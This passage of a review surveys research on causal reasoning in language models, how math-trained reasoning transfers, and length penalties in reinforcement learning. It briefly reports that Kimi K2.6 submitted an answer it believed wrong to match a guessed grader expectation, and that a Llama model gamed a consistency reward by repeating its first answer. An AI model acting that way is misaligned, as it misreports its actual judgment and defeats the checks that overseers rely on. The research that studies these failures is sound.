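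In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with CLadder's program and tested three recent OpenAI models on them, without reasoning and at medium reasoning effort. They also trained a random forest, a simple statistical model made of many decision trees, on superficial features such as the question's length, its first two probabilities, and whether it contains words like "increase". Each model's cell in the table gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

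| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall probability of an event | 93.8 | 74.9, 99.1 | 82.8, 98.9 | 90.2, 98.8 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 66.6, 94.1 | 70.5, 94.2 | 65.6, 93.2 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 50.7, 58.6 | 56.9, 94.5 | 73.1, 69.7 |
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8 | 94.2, 99.6 | 96.2, 99.6 | 97.4, 99.1 |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 48.6 | 62.2, 88.9 | 70.1, 94.0 | 72.2, 93.4 |
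| All ten types | 86.8 | 76.3, 91.7 | 81.4, 94.7 | 84.4, 93.5 |

Reasoning added 9 to 15 points overall and removed 58% to 72% of the errors. Each model was compared with itself, so differences between models can't explain the gains. The gains don't follow Pearl's levels, since correlation questions, which belong to the lowest level, gained as much as counterfactual ones. Questions about the average effect of an intervention gained little because the models already got at least 94% of them right. Many of those questions require only comparing the first two probabilities. So the amount of work a question takes seems to matter more than its level.

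Clarke and colleagues argue that high CLadder scores don't show causal reasoning. Their random forest did better overall than any model without reasoning. When they deleted the background conditions and the causal graph, which the formal method requires, five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted the necessary probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They conclude that the models most likely learned the patterns of CLadder's generator from copies of CLadder data in their training text.

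The scores by question type partly contradict that conclusion. Collider-bias questions have the simplest pattern, because CLadder's answer to "does X affect Y" in them is always no. In one of Vamosi's examples, talent and effort both help people get into an elite institution, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among those admitted. The correct answer to whether talent affects effort is no, because the correlation arises only from looking at admitted people, among whom the less talented have usually worked harder. A model that had learned the generator's patterns should get nearly all such questions right, but GPT-5.2 got 58.6% with reasoning and GPT-5.6 Sol got 69.7%.

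On the counterfactual questions with fixed rules, the random forest scored no better than chance using superficial features, but reasoning raised the three models' accuracy by 21 to 27 points, to about 90%. This is the study's best evidence that written steps help with the causal problem itself, although the models could have learned patterns that the random forest's features don't capture.

The deletions don't show that a model ignores the numbers when it has them, because it may fall back on common sense about the story only when they are missing. In some versions of CLadder, knowing which story a question comes from is often enough to predict the answer.

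Clarke and colleagues also used *CounterBench* (2025), a set of formal counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every commercial model scored close to 50%, which is chance. Reasoning changed GPT-5.5's score from 51.9% to 50.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 49.3% to 52.1%, both within the margin of error. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, got 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' CLadder skills don't transfer. But it would be strange for models this strong to gain nothing from reasoning on solvable logic questions, and a mismatch between the questions' conventions and the prompt could also produce these scores. Reading the models' reasoning on a few dozen questions would probably show which explanation is right. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to check that a model's answers stay consistent under hypothetical interventions.

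Vamosi tested two open reasoning models on all 10,112 questions in the original set. Qwen3-32B got 84.2%, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs got 78.0%. Both were weaker on counterfactuals, at 71.5% and 67.9%. Vamosi then had one model criticize the other's answer, with up to four turns if they disagreed. This raised overall accuracy to 89.4% when Qwen3 answered first and 87.5% when the other model did. Counterfactual accuracy rose to about 80% in both cases. The debate used more tokens, but it also added a second model with different weaknesses. Having each model criticize its own answers using as many tokens would show how much of the gain came from the extra reasoning.

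### From correlations to causes

Corr2Cause, another rule-given test, works in the opposite direction. It lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, and asks whether a causal claim must be true. One way to solve it is the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for working out causal graphs. Suppose A and B are correlated, B and C are correlated, and A and C are independent:

1. Link every pair of variables, then remove the link between A and C because they are independent.
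2. B is linked to both A and C, which are independent without holding B fixed. Both arrows must therefore point to B, giving A → B ← C.
3. Work out the direction of any remaining links. Here there are none.
4. Check the claim. "A causes B" must be true.

If A and C were instead correlated, and became independent only when B was held fixed, three graphs would fit: A → B → C, A ← B ← C, and A ← B → C. "A causes B" is true in only one of them, so it doesn't follow.

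With more variables, a solver has to keep track of many links, and writing out the steps makes this easier. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports that reasoning models did far better than GPT-4, which had an F1 score of 29.1 in the original test. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar used F1 because about 85% of the claims are false, so a model that always answered "false" would have about 85% accuracy without identifying any true claims.

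| Model | One prompt | Four prompts, one per stage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 (8,000 tokens) | 79.8 (over 25,000 tokens) |
| o3-mini | 66.3 (4,000 tokens) | 83.8 (11,000 tokens) |

The models used about three times as many tokens with four prompts as with one, and scored 15 to 18 points higher. But the four-prompt setup also gave detailed instructions for each stage and used a program to extract the results and pass them on in a clean format. The token counts include the prompts as well. Even the single prompt described the algorithm, so better instructions may partly explain the gap between GPT-4 and the reasoning models.

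In the four-prompt version, o3-mini's F1 fell at each stage, from 1.00 for finding the links to 0.99 for the arrows that meet at one variable, 0.95 for the remaining directions, and 0.84 for the final claim. Earlier mistakes carry over into later stages, which may also be harder in themselves. Reasoning makes these problems much more manageable, but a long derivation can still go wrong near the end.

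### Questions about a passage

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that fall between the rule-given and knowledge-based kinds. Each passage states what caused what, but in ordinary language, and the model has to work out what would happen if something changed. There are 4,145 passages, each with three multiple-choice questions that have five options. In one passage, a patient's blocked artery goes untreated for four hours and damages his heart.

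- **Discovery:** What caused the reduced blood flow to the heart? The passage gives the answer, which is the blockage.
- **Intervention:** What should happen if doctors perform a procedure that reopens the artery? Blood flow should return.
- **Counterfactual:** Would there have been less damage if doctors had found the blockage at the first screening? Yes.

Discovery is easier than Pearl's lowest level, because a model can often find the answer by looking for a word such as "causing". The best comparison of reasoning and ordinary models is between two versions of Qwen3-Next, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained to reason. These prompts included no worked examples.

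| Level | Instruct, direct answer | Instruct, told to reason | Thinking version | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 89.6 | 85.8 | 90.4 | 95.8 |
| Intervention | 75.1 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 92.8 |
| Counterfactual | 64.5 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 91.0 |

The thinking version's lead over direct answers grows from 1 point on discovery to 6 points on counterfactuals. With worked examples in the prompt, its lead on counterfactuals is similar, at 7 points. This pattern fits the idea that reasoning helps more when there is more to work out, but the 6-point lead amounts to only about 17% fewer errors on counterfactuals. Even that gain may not be entirely due to longer output, because the two versions also had different post-training.

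Chain-of-thought prompting lowered discovery scores by 0.7 to 5 points in all nine models tested with and without it. On counterfactuals, six of the nine improved and three got worse. When the passage already names the cause, reasoning seems to give a model more chances to switch from the right answer to a wrong one.

The types of error models make also change from level to level. Each wrong option represents one of four types of error. The counts below are for Gemini 3 Flash without a chain-of-thought prompt, recalculated from the published percentages.

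| Type of wrong option | Discovery | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| True according to the passage but causally irrelevant | 193 | 230 |
| Not supported by the passage | 122 | 705 |
| Contradicts the passage or the question | 51 | 367 |
| Swaps cause and effect | 57 | 93 |

Irrelevant facts make up 46% of the discovery errors but only 16% of the counterfactual ones, although their number hardly changes. The share falls because counterfactual questions produce many more answers that the passage doesn't support or that conflict with what the model has been told. For the blocked artery, an unsupported answer might add that the procedure halves the risk of death, which the passage doesn't say.

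More reasoning could reduce these errors if the model used it to recheck the passage, or increase them if the model used it to add plausible medical facts. Highlighting the relevant evidence in the prompt raised accuracy on counterfactuals by 4.6 points, which suggests that some of the errors come from not paying enough attention to the passage. The main error analysis covers only Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3-4B, not the thinking version, so it doesn't show which mistakes the added reasoning corrected.

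### When the causes come from everyday knowledge

Knowledge-based questions are the closest to common sense, and experiments on them say least about length.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six frontier models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Because these questions have no single right answer, another model, GPT-5.4, broke each response into causal links, checked whether the response supported them, and graded the whole response against a list of requirements for that question. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100. Responses often left out links between cause and effect or went back to describing the world as it is.

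GPT-5.5's causal links scored higher on science and technology questions (72.8) than on those about history and society (57.4). One possible reason is that physical laws limit what can follow from a change, while a social change can plausibly have many different outcomes. All six models had the same 4,096-token budget, so the scores don't show whether more reasoning would have helped. The scoring could also favor longer responses, because a response that spells out more mechanisms meets more of the requirements, even if a shorter one is equally well reasoned.

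*CaveBench* (2026) varies the effort level within a model. Its six-step questions are about the physical causes of what images show. On the same 200 questions, raising effort from low to high increased the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Both changes are probably too large to be due to chance, although the questions are not fully independent because they come from only 20 scenes.

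Sol's results also varied by scene, rising from 4 to 10 out of 10 on driven pendulums and falling from 7 to 5 on a test of stress patterns in a transparent material. A two-question drop could easily be chance. *CaveBench* suggests that higher effort can lead a model to attend to more details in an image without ensuring that it interprets them correctly. This explanation would fit Gemini's low starting score.

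Models that don't reason can also look better than they are. On *DMC-CF* (2026), which asks counterfactual questions about videos, a thinking model did much better overall than its non-thinking counterpart but worse on some subsets. *DMC-CF* says this is probably because the non-thinking model tended to answer "no" whenever the imagined change conflicted with the video. This shortcut scores higher than careful reasoning on questions where "no" happens to be correct.

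### Causal analysis of data

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested models on a more practical task. Each model received a story describing the causes at work and, for many tasks, a table of data. It could write and run code. Some questions had no answer, and the correct response was to say so. Twelve models took a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a hard exam of 200 tasks, three times each.

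Lower scores are better in this table, which shows eight of the twelve models. Tokens are averages per task.

| Model | Realistic exam: score, tokens | Hard exam: score, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21, 5,100 | 0.73, 16,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56, 31,200 | 1.42, 64,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.29, 25,000 | 0.63, 79,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35, 21,500 | 1.14, 55,100 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29, 74,900 | 0.97, 391,700 |
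| Kimi K2.6 | 0.38, 439,100 | 0.95, 1,119,500 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.27, 235,900 | 0.56, 1,006,900 |
| K2-MoVA 36B | 0.30, 455,800 | 0.97, 1,615,700 |

Token use varied almost a hundredfold on the hard exam and was not consistently related to score. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the realistic exam and used the fewest tokens, while GLM 5.3 scored highest on the hard exam with about a million tokens per task. Newer GPT and Kimi models typically did as well as their predecessors or better, with no more tokens. Leban and colleagues report the same for Claude, but Claude Fable 5.1, which scored better than Claude Opus 4.8, used 16% more tokens on the realistic exam and 43% more on the hard one.

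Each model ran at only one effort level (high, where available), so these results don't measure the effect of a larger budget. The models also differ in their training, and a better-trained model may need fewer attempts.

The token counts are a poor measure of reasoning because they include the prompt and any text resent with each call. Suppose a task starts with a 2,000-token prompt and the model writes 1,000 tokens per call. With one call, the count is 3,000. With 20 calls, the model writes 20,000 tokens, but the count rises about 83-fold to 250,000 because each call resends the whole conversation so far.

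Code also does much of the arithmetic that a model would otherwise work out in written steps. GPT-6 Astra typically wrote one script and submitted the result. Judgment remained hard, especially recognizing when there wasn't enough information to answer the question.

In one task, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the soil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The subsidy can help estimate irrigation's effect on erosion for farmers whose decision the subsidy changes, but not the average effect across all farmers. The correct answer is therefore that the average effect can't be determined from the information given.

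Leban and colleagues read the reasoning of six models on this task:

- GPT-5.5 gave the right answer in its first and only step.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro started with the wrong answer, argued against itself at length, and corrected it.
- Kimi K2.6 worked out the right answer but submitted the wrong one, because it guessed that the grader expected something simpler.
- Qwen 3.6 35B changed its mind four times in about 60 messages and ended up wrong.
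- Claude Opus 4.8 reached the wrong answer by assuming a simple linear relationship that the story never mentions.
- Gemma 4 26B never questioned whether the subsidy was enough, and spent its reasoning on how to label its answer.

Long reasoning corrected one of these answers but not others. Gemini corrected its answer because its reasoning included a check of whether the average effect could be determined from the subsidy. None of Qwen's messages included this check.

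## Does reasoning learned on mathematics and code carry over?

Reasoning learned on mathematics and code only sometimes carries over to commonsense questions. Training on mathematics has raised scores on some commonsense tests and lowered them on others, depending on the training method and the starting model. Training directly on everyday questions improves scores more reliably, as long as models can't answer those questions with a shortcut. So the weak gains on commonsense tests probably reflect how models were trained as well as the questions on the tests.

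### Training with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers trains a model toward the attempts that score above their group's average. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a form in which a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 8493 × 7 and two of them reach the right answer, 59451. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the whole text of the right attempts, including the chain of thought, more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely.

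In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem. That is over 1.6 million attempts, far too many for people to grade.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even in mathematics, a checking program may reject a correct answer because it is in an unexpected format. The problem is much worse for open-ended everyday questions, because they have many good answers. If the reference answer to why the ice cream melted is "someone unplugged the freezer", the program may give no reward for "the freezer had no power". *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) points out that rule-based checkers treat all answers that don't match as equally wrong, even those that are nearly right.

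Multiple-choice questions are easy to check, but they also reward lucky guesses. Suppose a model attempts a yes-or-no question eight times. Four attempts reason well and get it right, while the other four reason badly and two of those are right by chance. Those two get the same reward as the four sound attempts. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes this problem in models that reason about images, which can earn the reward for a right answer that their reasoning doesn't support. Lucky guesses are rarer on math problems with an answer like 59451, because bad reasoning almost never arrives at the right number.

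The answer key is also less certain when the right answer is only the most plausible one. Training on the earlier question about where to look for milk in the morning would discourage the reasoning that led to "doorstep". A disputable item used in training therefore changes the model, rather than only distorting a test score.

A model learns little from easy questions. If it answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all eight attempts will be correct 43% of the time. When they are, each attempt scores the same as the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

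### Fine-tuning on mathematical solutions

Developers could avoid these problems by training on mathematics, if the skills carried over. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. They trained the small model Mistral-7B on general conversations, either alone or mixed with short mathematical solutions.

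| Test | Conversations only | With solutions in words | With solutions in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 40.7 | 72.4 | 67.9 |
| WinoGrande | 75.8 | 72.9 | 70.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 32.5 | 32.8 | 34.5 |

Training on either kind of solution lowered scores on six of the eight general reasoning tests. (The paper's text gives the counts as seven and eight, but its table shows gains on two logic tests.) On WinoGrande, the clearest commonsense test of the eight, all five models in the comparison scored below their baselines, by 1 to 5.5 points. Three of the five had other kinds of mathematical or scientific training.

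Fine-tuning on long solutions had a different effect. Zhou and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with versions fine-tuned on at most about a thousand problems. Each cell gives accuracy and average output tokens.

| Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge | LogiQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 (254) | 65.4 (414) |
| 817 mathematics problems, long solutions | 95.9 (892) | 73.1 (2,303) |
| 1,000 mostly mathematical problems, long solutions | 95.4 (1,856) | 73.9 (3,854) |
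| The same 1,000 problems, short solutions | 80.6 (172) | 59.6 (208) |

After training on mathematics, the models also wrote long reasoning on other subjects, which helped. Training on the 817 problems removed 39% of the remaining errors on ARC-Challenge, though the gain in accuracy looks small.

The last two rows come closest to isolating the effect of solution length, because they use the same problems. But GPT-4o shortened the solutions by rewriting them, and the model fine-tuned on them scored 13 points lower on ARC-Challenge than it had without fine-tuning. The rewritten examples may have disrupted how the model gives its answers, so length probably doesn't explain the whole 15-point gap. The comparison also left out WinoGrande, so it doesn't show whether long solutions would prevent the loss there.

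In the study, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-32B's ARC-Challenge score from 79.7% to 92.2%, while its average output fell from 421 to 320 tokens. This was the base model, which had no previous post-training. The version with ordinary instruction training already scored 93.3%, so much of the gain may have come from learning to answer questions in the expected way.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same problems

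Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) directly compared imitation with reinforcement learning in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. Two learned to imitate solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote with its thinking mode on for one version and off for the other. The third learned by reinforcement learning from its own attempts.

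| Test | Base model | Imitating, thinking on | Imitating, thinking off | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The commonsense test, MC-TACO, covers knowledge about time, such as how long events usually last and what order they happen in. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score by 6.3 points, while training to imitate long solutions lowered it by 29.5.

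That drop probably overstates how much common sense the model lost. HaluEval tests whether models can tell factual statements from made-up ones, so guessing should score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% is mostly failing to give a usable answer, and the same problem may have lowered its MC-TACO score.

Huan and colleagues found that training by imitation changed a model's word choices much more than reinforcement learning did. When asked for a resignation email, the model trained by imitation chose 158 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 for the reinforcement learning model. The 158 included many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", habits of long mathematical reasoning that had carried over to a task that didn't need them.

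Their survey of existing models supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. All nine fine-tuned models got worse on tests that need little reasoning, while five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning improved. However, all six of those started from base models, which have more to gain from any post-training, whereas seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from instruction-trained ones.

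Later results show that reasoning learned through reinforcement learning doesn't always carry over well either. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems. On many tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't improve its results on every test.

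Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. On 240 questions, with 16 responses to each, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. The favored strategies help on a new task if they suit it, but hurt if they replace the one it needs. On this account, mathematics training would help with the car wash question if it made a model more likely to check what the task requires, and hurt if it made the model more likely to calculate with whatever number the question contains.

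Some skills may need their own training. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base gained about 20 points on MATH-500 whichever subject it trained on, but its logic and puzzle scores barely improved unless it trained on logic or puzzles.

### How training data can reward a shortcut

A model trained directly on everyday questions can earn the reward without learning the intended skill. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. They had a language model propose simple rules for answering each dataset's questions, then tested the rules on other questions from the same dataset. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 points. Four of the eight datasets had such a shortcut, including ToMi and HiToM.

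In ExploreToM, two rules are enough to answer 87% of the questions:

- If the question asks about a room, name the only room or the one the story emphasizes. This rule covers 58% of the questions and is right 98% of the time.
- If it asks about a container, name the last one mentioned. This covers the other 42% and is right 72% of the time.

Neither rule involves anyone's beliefs. Suppose a model sometimes tries to track what each character saw, but makes mistakes and gets 60% of the container questions right that way. Naming the last container gets 72% right, so it earns more reward on average. Training then shifts the model towards that rule and away from the reasoning it was supposed to teach.

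Some rules the audit found are not flaws. For ToMi's questions about where an object "really" is, the answer is always the last container, and a person would answer the same way. The rule does not help predict where someone who left the room will look.

Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM and then tested them on HiToM as well. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model:

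| Training | ExploreToM | HiToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 38.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.4 | 32.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, no reasoning | 95.8 | 32.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 93.2 | 31.3 |

With all three methods, the model nearly solved ExploreToM but got worse at HiToM, and the same happened with the 7-billion-parameter model. Writing out reasoning didn't prevent the decline. HiToM also has a shortcut, since a rule based on when one of the named characters leaves gets 95% of its questions right. But that shortcut is different from ExploreToM's, and the models didn't learn it from training on ExploreToM.

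### Practice on belief questions without known shortcuts

The results were much better on OpenToM, a set of stories in which the audit found no shortcut. Its questions are about where characters think an object is or how a character feels about what someone did.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 46.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers alone | 77.4 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, no reasoning | 60.1 | 78.7 |
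| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 83.0 | 89.1 |

The last two rows use the same learning method with and without a chain of thought, and reasoning adds 10.4 points for the 7B model. Without the questions about attitudes, the gap is 5.5 points. On those questions, the version without reasoning got 36%, no better than the untrained model, while supervised fine-tuning got 65% and reinforcement learning with reasoning got 76%. The version without reasoning may have failed to learn because it gave the same immediate answer in every attempt at a question, so no attempt scored above the average.

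Of the models that answer without written reasoning, the one trained with supervised fine-tuning is stronger, and the model that reasons scores 6 points higher than it. Those two models differ in training method as well as in whether they reason. The learning rate listed for supervised fine-tuning is only a twentieth of the one for reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned models may have been undertrained.

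Other tests suggest that the reasoning model learned something more general. When Zhong and colleagues changed a word or two in each story, such as "like" to "dislike", to reverse the right answer, the reasoning model's accuracy fell by 8 points and the fine-tuned model's by 17. Reasoning training on OpenToM alone raised the 7B model's score on ToMATO, a set of conversations, from 67.5% to 70.4%, while supervised fine-tuning on OpenToM lowered it to 56.8%.

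The model gained 43 points on OpenToM but only 2.9 on a closely related test, so most of what it learned seems to be specific to OpenToM's stories and questions. The results of the Com² training experiment may be similarly specific, because its training and test questions came from the same process.

### Rewarding consistency

A reward doesn't have to come from an answer key. *Better Think Thrice* rewards double counterfactual consistency, which means that a model returns to its original answer after changing a question and then undoing the change. In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog and the rest are OLED:

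1. The model answers the original question: 40 − 10 − 5 = 25 OLED TVs.
2. It makes up a change, such as a promotion that sells 5 more smart TVs with the total still 40, and answers 20.
3. It undoes the change by canceling the promotion, and answers again: 25.

The model passes because its first and third answers match. It fails if it undoes the change incorrectly. In another example, Phi-4, a Microsoft model, raised a child's total number of toys from 62 to 70. It then restored the total but also removed two stuffed animals, so its answer went from 14 to 16.

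The check can serve as a filter, where the model tries again until the two answers agree, or as a training signal, with a reward of 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. The researchers tested both uses on six models, the largest being Phi-4. Both usually improved accuracy on GSM8K problems with an added condition or irrelevant information, and training helped slightly more than filtering. The Qwen models were an exception on problems with irrelevant information, apparently because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their usual reasoning. On altered code problems, the Llama models improved and the others got worse. On ordinary GSM8K problems, neither use improved accuracy much, if at all, over worked examples alone.

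The filter used much more output than the methods it beat. It averaged about four attempts per question, each with three answers, or roughly twelve answers in total. A majority vote among twelve ordinary answers would be a fairer comparison.

A model can also take a shortcut to this reward by repeating its first answer. A small Llama model did this after five rounds of training. It gave a man's age as 55 when the correct answer was 0, reasoned in the third step that the answer should be a random number, and then wrote 55 again. The researchers recommend stopping training early or hiding the first answer from the model during the third step.

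The experiments covered only mathematics and code. On everyday questions, a model could give consistent but wrong answers without cheating. Asked whether to walk or drive to the car wash 100 meters away, it might say "walk", switch to "drive" when the distance becomes 10 kilometers, and return to "walk" when the distance is restored. It would earn the full reward even though "walk" is wrong, because the car has to be at the car wash.

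### Rewarding answers that no program can check

Another approach sets the reward to the probability the model gives a reference answer after writing its reasoning, so the model's own answer doesn't have to match the reference. *DARL* (2026) builds on this idea and tries to keep the model's answers varied. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of the approach, using two models with 3 billion parameters.

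For long answers, the raw probability is too small to be a useful reward. If a model gives each token of a 50-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Raising each token's probability to 0.55 makes the answer over 100 times as likely, but the reward is still practically zero. The logarithm of the probability rises from −34.7 to −29.9, which is a clear improvement for the model to learn from.

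With the logarithm as the reward, the models did about as well in mathematics as with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, but they nearly stopped reasoning on data with long answers. The table shows the average length of the chain of thought; a length of about 5 tokens means the chain is empty.

| Training data | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (short, checkable answers) | 222, 381 | 327, 299 |
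| Alpaca (general requests) | 84, 17 | 134, 14 |
| Mathematical proofs | 226, 5 | 474, 9 |

Alpaca is the closest of the three datasets to everyday questions. After training, the models predicted its reference answers about as well as models fine-tuned to answer without reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues stopped the reasoning chains from shrinking by penalizing short ones, but the models then did worse.

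This could mean that reasoning adds little to such answers. It may also reflect the reward, which measures how well a model predicts the wording of one reference answer, so thinking may improve the model's own answer without raising the reward. The training may also have been too short. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar reward beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers after about ten times as much training.

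## Can post-training cut unnecessary output without losing accuracy?

Post-training can remove most of a model's reasoning on ordinary commonsense questions with little or no loss of accuracy. In mathematics it can remove roughly a third, and larger cuts usually reduce accuracy on the hardest problems. The largest cut on a commonsense test, from 286 tokens to 8, came from prompting alone.

Output is unnecessary if removing it leaves accuracy unchanged. For the earlier example of 2 + 3, *Gold-Switch* (2025) reports that QwQ used 901 tokens and an ordinary model from the same family used 7, so nearly all of QwQ's output was unnecessary. Most cases are less obvious, because a model writes much the same text when it is rechecking a right answer as when it is about to catch a mistake.

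Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, blocked words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in a small model trained on R1's outputs. Its answers on MATH-500 became about 1,000 tokens shorter, and accuracy stayed about the same at every difficulty level. On average those tokens were unnecessary, though some may still have been useful. The share of failures due to endless rechecking or truncated answers fell from 86% to 37%, so if total accuracy didn't rise, other kinds of failure must have become more common.

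### Charging for length

The most direct method is to make tokens cost something in reinforcement learning. In its simplest form:

reward = chance of a correct answer − λ × (output tokens ÷ 1,000)

Here λ is how much accuracy a thousand extra tokens must add to be worth generating. At λ = 0.1, they must raise the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points.

Suppose that on a commonsense question, 300 tokens give a model an 80% chance of being right and 10 tokens give it 79%. On a mathematics question, 3,000 tokens give 80% and 10 tokens give 40%. These are the rewards for the long answer, then the short one:

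| λ | Commonsense question | Mathematics question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.794, 0.790 | 0.740, 0.400 |
| 0.10 | 0.770, 0.789 | 0.500, 0.399 |
| 0.20 | 0.740, 0.788 | 0.200, 0.398 |

The short commonsense answer earns the higher reward once λ exceeds about 0.034 (0.01 ÷ 0.29). The long mathematics answer earns the higher reward until λ reaches about 0.134 (0.40 ÷ 2.99). Between those values, the same penalty shortens the commonsense answer but not the mathematics answer. The commonsense answer still loses a point of accuracy, because the reward lets a shorter answer make up for lower accuracy.

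If the penalty per token is too high, training shortens answers so much that accuracy falls. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on this kind of reward with a penalty of 0.005 per token (λ = 5). After 50 steps, its average answer on GSM8K had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The paper presents this as evidence that penalizing length isn't enough. But the average reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, so the training did improve what it was set up to optimize, and a smaller penalty might have preserved more accuracy.

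Penalizing wrong answers for length can also teach the model to give up quickly, because if every attempt at a hard question fails, the shortest one gets the highest reward. The standard formula in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) avoids this by applying the length penalty only to correct answers and giving wrong ones a reward of 0. Even so, the paper notes that simply adding a length penalty often lowers accuracy, partly because one penalty doesn't suit questions of different difficulty.

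Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, deal with this by comparing answers only with other answers to the same question:

1. The model writes eight answers to a problem, and a program checks them.
2. The program finds the average length of the correct answers and their standard deviation.
3. Each wrong answer gets 0. Each correct one gets 1 − α × s, where s rises from 0 for very short answers to 1 for very long ones.

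With α = 0.2, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.946 if it is one standard deviation shorter than average and 0.854 if it is one standard deviation longer. These rewards are the same whether the average is 500 tokens or 10,000, so the model isn't penalized more just because a problem is hard. Even a very long correct answer gets at least 0.8, which is always more than a wrong answer gets.

Arora and Zanette trained two small reasoning models on 3,200 mathematics problems, with a penalty for longer answers whose strength is set by α. At α = 0.1, the larger model's token use on MATH-500 fell from about 4,000 to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1 point. Compared with the same training without a penalty, α = 0.2 cut token use by 77% on GSM8K but only 22% on AIME 2024, so the penalty mostly shortened answers to the easier problems. The highest setting, α = 0.4, shortened answers quickly but reduced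 accuracy more.

A common form of reinforcement learning would remove this control, because it divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels α, so a tiny penalty affects training as much as a large one. Arora and Zanette saw accuracy drop sharply when they tried this division. The same problem could easily arise on commonsense questions, since a model often gets all eight attempts right.

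The best test of what a penalty does by itself is in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which trained the same model with and without one. The averages cover four mathematics tests, one coding test and GPQA:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.3 | 9,988 |
| Trained without a length penalty | 45.7 | 6,613 |
| Trained with an adaptive penalty on individual steps | 46.5 | 4,367 |
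| Trained with a fixed penalty on every step | 42.7 | 2,930 |

Most of the accuracy gain came from training without a penalty. The adaptive penalty then removed another third of the tokens without lowering accuracy, including on GPQA. The fixed penalty lowered accuracy by 2 points on MATH-500 and 7 on AIME 2024 compared with no penalty.

### Training on shortened reasoning

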